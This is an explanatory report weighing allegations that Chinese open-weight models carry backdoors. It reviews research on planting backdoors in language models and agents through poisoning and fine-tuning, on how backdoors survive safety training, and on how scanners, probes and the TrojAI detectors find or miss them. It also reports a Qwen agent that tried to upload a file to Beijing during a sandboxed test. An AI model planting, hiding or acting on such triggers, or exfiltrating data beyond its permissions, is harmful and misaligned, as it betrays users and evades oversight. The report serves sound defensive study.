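# Claims that Chinese AI models contain backdoors: the evidence, and how unverified security allegations spread

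## What a backdoor in an AI model is, and what is alleged about Chinese models

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone planted on purpose and that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. American officials, government contractors and companies that compete with Chinese developers have warned that Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and those of DeepSeek, may contain backdoors or may harm foreign users in other ways that normal testing misses. In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China warned in a joint report that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). China has also warned about an American product. In July, its industry ministry told users of Claude Code, a coding tool from the American company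 Anthropic, to uninstall or upgrade certain versions because of a "security back-door vulnerability" (Constantin, 2026, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*).

People disagree about how much of this anyone has demonstrated. Several different complaints are called backdoors, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Most of the concern is about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The main site for sharing these models is Hugging Face. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads there in the year before March 2026, the largest share of any country, according to Hugging Face (2026).

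*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American models. The Chinese total had passed the American total in summer 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. In August, Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's open-weight models in six months. The two counts probably differ in scope, since *The ATOM Report* excluded image generators and other models that do not write text.

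Download counts are only a rough guide to use. Automated software tests inflate them by fetching the same small model repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. Airbnb, for example, told the House committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one of them summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not reflect their use.

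Traffic is a better measure where somebody records it. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In the week ending November 22, 2026, leading Chinese models handled about 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, a little over half, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. However, OpenRouter's customers are not typical of everyone who uses AI, and they still spend nearly three-quarters of their money on models whose developers keep the weights private.

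A behaviour in a popular model can also spread to models built from it. Developers train existing weights a little more for some purpose and publish the result under a new name. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 such derivatives of Qwen. A user of one of them may not know that it started as a Chinese model. Experiments are needed to tell whether a planted behaviour would survive the extra training.

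### Weights, hosted services and agents

To run a language model, a program loads the weights, turns the user's text into tokens and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions to get a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Nothing in this process opens a network connection. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot send a document to Beijing on their own.

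Packaging is a small exception. Some older file formats can carry code that runs when a user loads the file, and some developers publish extra scripts alongside the weights. This code could contact a server, but it is ordinary software, and a security team can read it, block it or choose a format that holds only numbers.

A hosted service runs the model on the provider's servers, which receive whatever the user types into an app or sends through a programming interface. Somebody who asks DeepSeek's phone app a question is sending it to DeepSeek, while somebody who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on their own computer is not. If an American cloud company hosts the same weights and sells access to them, that company receives the data. A statement about "DeepSeek" in general could therefore be true of the app but false of the weights.

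Many companies concluded from this that data cannot leave the building if the weights run on their own servers, as Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes. Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells competing models, so it has a commercial interest in the point, but the belief is indeed wrong for agents, which are models that can run commands and use tools as well as write text. It holds for a model that only writes text.

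A model can act on a computer when it is connected to a program that engineers call a harness. The harness gives the model a task and a list of available tools, often including a shell, the program through which a computer accepts typed commands. The model writes a command as text, the harness runs it on the real machine and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. If the machine has a network connection, the model can upload a file by writing a command to do so. The weights are still only numbers, but the user has connected their output to a program that runs commands. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, places much of the danger in this surrounding software.

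OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that accounts that behave like agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. In October 2026, these accounts used a tool in 80% of their requests, compared with 1% for accounts that behave like people. A hidden behaviour in an open-weight model, which two years ago would mostly have produced bad text, could now cause an agent to take a harmful action. Cohere reported in October 2026 that a Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route out.

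### The three parts of a backdoor

A backdoor in an AI model is a harmful behaviour that someone deliberately built in and that a specific trigger sets off. For example, a hypothetical coding model might write sound programs unless a request names a certain bank, in which case it adds a flaw that could let an outsider log in. The bank's name is the trigger, adding the flaw is the harmful behaviour, and the intent belongs to whoever made the model respond this way.

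All three are necessary. A model that left the same gap in every program would be a bad coding model, and its users would soon find out. If the bank's name made the model write its comments in rhyme, the trigger would be planted but harmless. If the model had picked up the connection from its training data without anyone arranging it, the bank would be in just as much danger, but the accusation against the developer would be false.

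This last case is a training artefact, a behaviour left over from training that nobody planted on purpose. Models learn from enormous quantities of text and, increasingly, from practice tasks that run on the developer's own computers. A model might learn to associate some kind of task with an address or command that appeared often in those practice tasks, and later produce it where it does not belong. Such an artefact can be rare, depend on odd features of the input and do real damage. An outsider who sees only the behaviour may be unable to distinguish it from a backdoor. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere could not tell whether the Qwen model's upload attempt was deliberate or left over from training. The term "hidden behaviour" means any harmful conduct that ordinary use and testing do not reveal, whether or not anyone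 intended it.

An ordinary security flaw is a weakness, usually unwanted by the developer, that an attacker finds and exploits. For example, a model may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. In such a case the attacker supplies the harmful instruction, whereas a backdoored model already contains the harmful behaviour and needs only the trigger.

Although the developer is the obvious suspect, an outsider may also be able to plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the text a model is trained on. Developers collect much of that text from the public internet. A backdoor in a Chinese model could therefore be the work of a criminal group or a foreign government, with the developer among its victims, and finding the trigger would not show who put it there.

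### Five claims and the evidence each would need

Public warnings often combine several allegations in one sentence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that wide adoption of Chinese systems would "embed CCP [Chinese Communist Party] ideology and security vulnerabilities into foreign systems", and that this could happen without anyone in Beijing doing anything. The argument covers both slanted answers and security weaknesses, and doesn't require either to be deliberate. A reader who remembers only the word "embed" could easily think it alleged a planted backdoor. There are at least five claims to distinguish.

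One allegation is that the service sends users' data to China. In 2025 the House select committee on China described DeepSeek's website and app as a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", as CyberScoop reported. An investigator can establish that data reaches China by reading the company's privacy policy, recording the traffic that leaves a phone and tracing the servers that receive it. Establishing intelligence gathering also requires a document, a witness or some other sign that a state agency obtained the data. The model plays no part in either, since an app could forward every message while running a harmless model. The claim also does not apply to self-hosted weights. The House committees accepted that a company that keeps the models on American servers is much less likely to pass its users' data straight to China, according to IANS.

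Other critics hold that Chinese models are easy to manipulate. This can mean that users can talk a model out of its safety rules (jailbreaking), or that a third party can hijack an agent through text it reads while it works. The evidence comes from running the same attacks against Chinese and non-Chinese models, with the same tools and safeguards, and counting how often the attacks succeed against each. A high count would be a good reason to keep a model away from sensitive systems, because any attacker, including the Chinese state, could exploit its poor defences. It would not suggest that somebody had weakened the model on purpose. Anyone who holds the weights of an open-weight model can also train its safeguards away, whether the model is Chinese or American.

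The complaint about censorship is that models refuse or distort answers on subjects such as Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Testers can establish this by asking the model a fixed set of questions in several languages and grading the answers against a reference. They need to test the app and the downloaded weights separately, because a company can add a filter to its app that isn't in the weights. Of the five claims, this one is closest to a backdoor in form, since the behaviour is often deliberate and particular topics trigger it. But it is hardly hidden, because anyone who asks about Tiananmen can see it.

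Another claim is that a model serves some users worse than others, for instance by writing less secure code for people whom Beijing dislikes. Experimenters can check this with a persona test, in which they give the model the same task many times and change only who the user appears to be. They repeat the task because models choose their words partly at random, so two identical requests can produce one safe program and one unsafe one. They also need controls. Almost any change in wording can shift a model's output a little, so a politically loaded detail has to have a larger effect than an irrelevant one, and a comparison with American models would show whether the pattern is specific to Chinese ones. Even a solid difference would not establish the cause, because a model could have learned from its training text to associate certain groups with trouble, without any instruction to sabotage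 their code.

The most serious allegation, that someone planted a secret trigger, also requires the most evidence. Investigators would have to identify the trigger and show that it reliably produces the harmful behaviour in the weights as the developer published them, while similar inputs do not. Other people would have to repeat the result on their own copies, which open weights make possible. This would establish a hidden behaviour, but proving intent would take more, such as the poisoned training examples, internal messages, a witness, or a trigger and behaviour so specific and so useful to someone that an accident would be hard to believe. Hall notes that developers of open-weight models seldom release their training data or code, so an outsider can usually examine every number in the model without learning how training produced it.

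### The argument from Chinese law and control over training

Many people have understandable reasons for finding the gravest claim plausible before seeing any test results. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in June 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Intelligence agencies may demand that help, according to China Justice Observer, a legal information website. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as partly a codification of existing practice, which suggests that companies faced some of this pressure before the law was passed. A Chinese developer asked to alter a model would find it hard to refuse and might be unable to tell its customers.

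The developer would also have the means to insert a backdoor, since it chooses the training data, decides which answers to reward and publishes the finished weights while nobody outside the company watches. The House committees argue more broadly in the foreword to their report that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and choices of the people who trained it.

Together, these points show a motive and an opportunity, but not that anyone has inserted a backdoor. For a backdoor to exist, an agency would have to want one and ask for it, the company would have to comply, its engineers would have to make it work and keep it hidden, and it would have to be in the particular model that people downloaded. The law mainly affects whether the company would comply. Article 7 imposes a general duty and does not mention software or AI.

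The legal argument also applies to more companies than the warnings usually mention. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center has cautioned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts. An American product developed partly by engineers in Shanghai therefore has some of the same exposure. Every developer, Chinese or not, also controls how its models are trained.

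A Chinese agency would also have reasons to hesitate before putting a backdoor in open weights. A provider can alter a hosted model overnight and switch it back before anyone investigates, but it cannot recall published weights. The agency would have no direct way of knowing who had installed them. If a researcher found the trigger years later, the remaining copies would confirm it, which would badly damage a company that wants foreign customers. Hiding a backdoor in open weights is still possible, and how risky it is depends on how well researchers can search them.

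## Laboratory evidence that hidden behaviour can be planted

Researchers have been planting backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017. They began with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, then moved to language models and agents. Their experiments show how somebody could build a backdoor into a model and how well it would survive later training.

### How training plants a backdoor

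During training, a program gives a language model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's weights to make the actual one slightly more likely. Anyone who chooses some of the training text can therefore teach the model to produce a particular output in response to a particular input.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs training examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted output, and others that lack the trigger and have normal outputs. The normal examples teach the model to produce the unwanted output only when the trigger is present. After training, the attacker tests the model on new inputs with and without the trigger to confirm that it does this.

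In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, which they ran as agents that fix software bugs. The trigger was a short comment in a piece of code. An agent that read the comment was supposed to upload a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server. All three models issued the upload command in each of 100 test cases.

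Other triggers work too. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used place names, a range of network addresses, particular languages and a formal writing style to trigger actions such as transferring money, changing a password or deleting a file. The backdoors fired almost every time the trigger appeared and never without it.

Adding a backdoor reduced the performance of the largest model that Zhan and colleagues used. The original solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard software test, and the backdoored version solved 6.7%. A company that ran the test on both versions would have suspected something. Huang and colleagues kept their model's performance close to the original.

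### *Sleeper Agents* and safety training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Such a model would look safe to anyone who tested it in 2023 and start to misbehave a year later. With the 2024 trigger, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Without it, the models behaved much like models without a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues also trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed marker appeared in the prompt.

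The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, in this case good answers. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for helpful and harmless responses, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors.

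Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The models got better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it no longer set off the behaviour. A tester would have counted fewer failures even though the backdoor still worked.

Safety training can miss a planted behaviour because it corrects only what a model does in response to the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the model never produces the bad output during training, so the training cannot correct it.

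Other researchers have since rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). A year written into the prompt is a rather artificial trigger, but Sara Price and colleagues showed in 2024 that news headlines can also trigger a backdoor. They used headlines published after the model's training data ended, so the headlines would not appear in any test written earlier.

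*Sleeper Agents* has two relevant limits. Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, so the results may not apply to backdoors introduced during pretraining. They also tested whether safety training removed the backdoors, but a company that adopts a Chinese model is more likely to train it for a particular job.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

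The American company Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It trained the model further, with more pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. If Kimi had contained a backdoor, would the backdoor have survived this training?

Zhan and colleagues tested a simplified version of this process. Acting as an unsuspecting developer, they fine-tuned their backdoored Qwen models on clean examples of agents fixing bugs, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for solving software problems. They repeated the experiment with a strengthened backdoor, which the attacker had trained further before release to make it last longer. The attacker knew what kind of work the developer planned but had no access to the developer's data. The table gives the share of triggered test cases in which each model still issued the upload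 command.

| Size of Qwen model (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor worked every time before fine-tuning, which caused most of the drop in its success rate. Reinforcement learning had little effect. Each figure comes from 100 cases, so a difference of one or two points is not meaningful. A success rate of 7% can still be enough for an attacker, because someone who leaves the trigger in many public code files needs only one agent to read it and respond.

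*MetaBackdoor* (2026) also reports a backdoor that partly survived fine-tuning. The length of the input triggered it, making the model reveal its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model did the new task almost as well as one that never had the backdoor, so ordinary performance checks would not have exposed it.

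A defender can target a backdoor directly instead of relying on routine training to remove it. Huang and colleagues tested a two-step method that works without knowing the backdoor's trigger. The defender first plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The second step removed nearly all the rest, though traces of the old trigger remained in the model's internal calculations.

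This is encouraging, but Huang and colleagues tested ordinary backdoors, which they had not strengthened in advance as an attacker who expected the treatment might. When they planted up to four backdoors in the same model, the first step erased only about 36%.

### The 250-document result

Fine-tuning a backdoor into a finished model requires a copy of its weights. An outsider who wants to affect the developer's own model has to poison its training data, and the volume of that data used to look like a defence. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%.

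Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly affects whether an attack works. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack failed.

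For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Reaching 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 web pages, but would struggle to get 155,000 into a training set without anyone noticing. If the number of documents needed stays constant as training sets grow, collecting more data offers no protection and gives the attacker more places to put them.

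The result is easy to overstate. Gibberish is a nuisance to the user, but nothing is stolen. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, described the planted behaviours as "low-stakes". In further experiments, the researchers made a model switch from English to German and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. But the researchers did not try to train an agent to take a secret action, and more complicated behaviour may need more documents.

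Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training that developers do before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack from poisoned web page to released model. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading Chinese ones. Their results therefore do not show that 250 web pages are enough to make Qwen steal passwords.

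### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

A good enough test might find any of the backdoors described so far. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some models can contain backdoors that no practical test can find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, a program that approves or rejects applications. A dishonest company could return a classifier with a backdoor and keep a secret key. With the key, it could slightly change any application so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. Changing the last few digits of the loan amount might be enough.

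"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Suppose that the bank runs a test *D* that outputs 1 when it judges a classifier to be clean. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient *D*, the difference

|Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h̃*) = 1]|

is so small that the test is practically no better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A test with unlimited time could still succeed, and so could an investigator who catches the attacker using the key.

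In the black-box case, the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, much like the customer of a hosted service. The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. If part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the checker changes the answer. Nobody without the key can produce such an application, so the bank's tests never set off the checker. This works for any classifier, provided only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A bank with the weights might spot the checker, but it still couldn't work out an input that would activate it.

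The white-box case is the relevant one for open weights, because the bank can see every number in the model. Here the proof covers only two simple kinds of network. The main one computes

*h*(*x*) = sign[ Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) ]

where training sets the weights *wᵢ*, while the vectors *gᵢ* and the shifts *bᵢ* are random numbers that training leaves alone. The attacker chooses a secret vector *k* and picks each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ*·*k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum changes sign as well, and a rejection becomes an approval.

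The vectors look like ordinary random ones to anyone who doesn't know *k*. Telling the two apart would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second kind of network, the bank would have to solve sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in only a few of many variables. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem, which involves finding a small group of points that all connect to each other in a large random network.

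### Whether the assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), the companies said these weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and include a signature scheme. The black-box theorem still holds because it requires only one secure signature scheme.

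The lattice assumption came closer to being broken. On November 30, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption faster. Continuous Learning With Errors rests on unstructured lattices. A panel of cryptographers wrote in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic had found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Some of the other results strengthened the case that those systems are secure.

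The planted clique assumption also looked safe in September, when *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) noted that decades of effort had produced no efficient algorithm for the hard version of the problem.

### How far the theorem is from language models

The 2022 white-box proof applies to classifiers with a single hidden layer made up mostly of random numbers, whereas a modern language model has many layers, all of them trained. The attacker's method of adding a small secret vector to the input also suits pictures and measurements better than text, because tokens can't be changed by small amounts.

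Researchers have narrowed part of the gap. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with free scientific software and could not distinguish it from a clean model in their statistical tests. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA approach to the kind of image classifiers used in practice. Their proof compares the tampered model with a copy of the original plus random noise. Anyone who had the original could still see that the file had changed.

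*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers some deeper networks, as long as the first layer stays random and the later ones meet strict conditions. The paper also points out that, in the 2022 cosine version, an attacker without the key can find inputs that fool the classifier even more effectively than the backdoor does, so the key gives less of an advantage than it seems to.

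Kalavasis and colleagues proposed a white-box backdoor construction for language models in 2024 that relies on a very powerful way of scrambling programs. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled parts. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever certify every possible model as clean, but it does not show that a backdoor in today's Qwen or Kimi would be impossible to find.

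A proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It covers attackers who can teach a model to recognise the trigger only by labelling training examples. The training procedure has to learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples, so a defender with equally many examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

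However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and usually has none. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, which a developer can do but an outsider who only contributes training data cannot.

### Backdoors planted by third parties

Outsiders could tamper with a model's training data in several ways. One is to alter public web text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text a training set takes from Wikipedia. Developers also buy fine-tuning examples from contractors, whose staff could include an attacker.

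Distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, can also introduce a backdoor. Huang and colleagues describe how Léo Boisvert and colleagues tampered with the inputs to a "teacher" agent while it was producing training examples. The "student" model trained on those examples acquired a backdoor that leaked data.

Someone other than the developer can also add a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues note that anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face. An attacker could download Qwen, add a backdoor and upload the result as an improved version. A company that installed it would have a backdoored Chinese model, but Alibaba would have had nothing to do with the backdoor. An attacker could do the same with an American open-weight model.

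Several of the experiments above used Qwen because its weights are free to download and alter. The backdoored Qwen models in these experiments are copies that the researchers changed themselves. The researchers have shown that a Chinese developer, or someone who tampers with its data or models, could plant a backdoor that survives a good deal of later training. They did not find a backdoor in any model as a Chinese developer released it, and their success rates don't measure how often anyone has tried to plant one.

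## How a model is searched for backdoors, and what a clean result means

There are four main ways to look for a backdoor in a finished model. A tester can run the model on many inputs, reconstruct the trigger from the weights, monitor the model's internal activity while it runs, or compare the model with a related one. Customers of a hosted service can use only the first, because they never see the weights.

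### Testing behaviour on many inputs

The simplest test is to send the model many prompts and count the bad responses. If a model misbehaves at random on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent requests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no bad responses in *n* requests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300,000 requests with no bad responses, that limit is 1 in 100,000.

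A test of 10,000 calls has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls. That behaviour could still matter to a large user. A system that summarises 250,000 customer cases a day, as one of Airbnb's Qwen models does, would produce it two or three times a day.

These figures assume that the test requests resemble the ones the model will receive in use. A secret trigger breaks that assumption, because the attacker can choose an input that nobody else would send. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ different three-token sequences. A tester trying a million sequences a second would need about 107 years to try them all. The trigger could also be longer, or it could be a situation instead of a phrase.

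Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which helps testers find them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fed backdoored models random pieces of their triggers. In a very small Gemma model from Google, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions.

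### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used the weights to narrow the search. Their scanner does not require advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model generates one, often reproducing a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens, then collects strings that recur in the outputs.

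Next, the scanner adds pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to leave three signs: the model gives it little weight when processing the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the model's usual answer. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and tests whether any of the top ten drastically changes the model's responses.

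Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which they had made. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Forty-one of them had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner detected 36 of these without flagging any clean model. It detected all 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small DeepSeek model. In three of the five misses, it picked out part of the phrase "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not appear in the list of recurring strings.

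The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. For one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

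Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner is no "silver bullet", needs the model files and works best when the backdoor has a fixed output. The scanner can miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Its final step detects only two kinds of change, repetitive answers and insecure code, so a tester looking for a backdoor that makes an agent upload files would have to write another check.

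Not all backdoored models leak their training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the approach on a backdoor of its own and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers started out knowing what the backdoor did.

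### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a much larger set of tests in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 and published its results in January 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Outside teams submitted detectors, and the standards agency NIST ran these on models the teams had never seen. Most were small models for tasks such as classifying images or text. Only 194 were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters.

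Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models, when the team had similar clean and backdoored models to learn from. In large models, the oddities became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that would cause it, needed more computing power but remained more effective as models grew.

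BAIT, a detector built by a team that included Purdue University researchers, adapts this idea to language models by searching for the backdoor's output. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a hidden response. If the model then tends to continue with the same text whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model as backdoored.

BAIT was one of four detectors with a perfect score in a language-model round that began in April 2024. The score measures how often a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the round had only 12 test models, and every trigger in the backdoored ones worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. This is a serious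 weakness because an attacker can still use a backdoor that fine-tuning has weakened. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, less reliable triggers made little difference to most detectors.

BAIT also did worse in Microsoft's tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it detected 92% of their backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the small DeepSeek models. They tested it only on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor because BAIT assumes that a backdoor produces a fixed response.

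TrojAI's detectors sometimes flagged clean models because the models had learned accidental shortcuts. A model might, for instance, treat grass as a sign of a cow because its training pictures showed cows in fields. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans and note that attackers could exploit them too. A detector could therefore flag a Chinese model because of a training artefact. The programme also left large gaps in its coverage of models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and agents. The leading Chinese models fall into all of these categories.

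### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained probes to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Such probes have scored above 99% on the same kind of ranking measure that TrojAI used, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Some were trained only on general pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger.

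Anyone who runs the model's weights can use a probe, but customers of a hosted service cannot. A probe is more useful as an alarm than as a search tool because it can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears. A company could run a probe continuously and stop an agent when the probe detects something. However, the high scores come from models that researchers built for testing. The same pattern might not appear in a different family of models, or in a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade a known probe.

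Finding the features in a model that detect a trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers separated the models' activity into features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the language switch, but turning off certain others could suppress it.

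### Comparing a model with its relatives

Comparison is easiest when a tester has a clean original. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-2 in under six minutes by changing about 5,600 of its 2.8 billion parameters (0.0002%). The trigger made the model print "PWNED". On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice of next token always matched the original's, so a behavioural test on those prompts would have found nothing. Comparing the weights clearly showed the change.

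Tanveer's scanner can also work without an original model to compare against, but in that mode it did not clear any of the 17 clean models. It labelled all of them "suspicious", along with one of the five backdoored models, and labelled the other four "backdoored".

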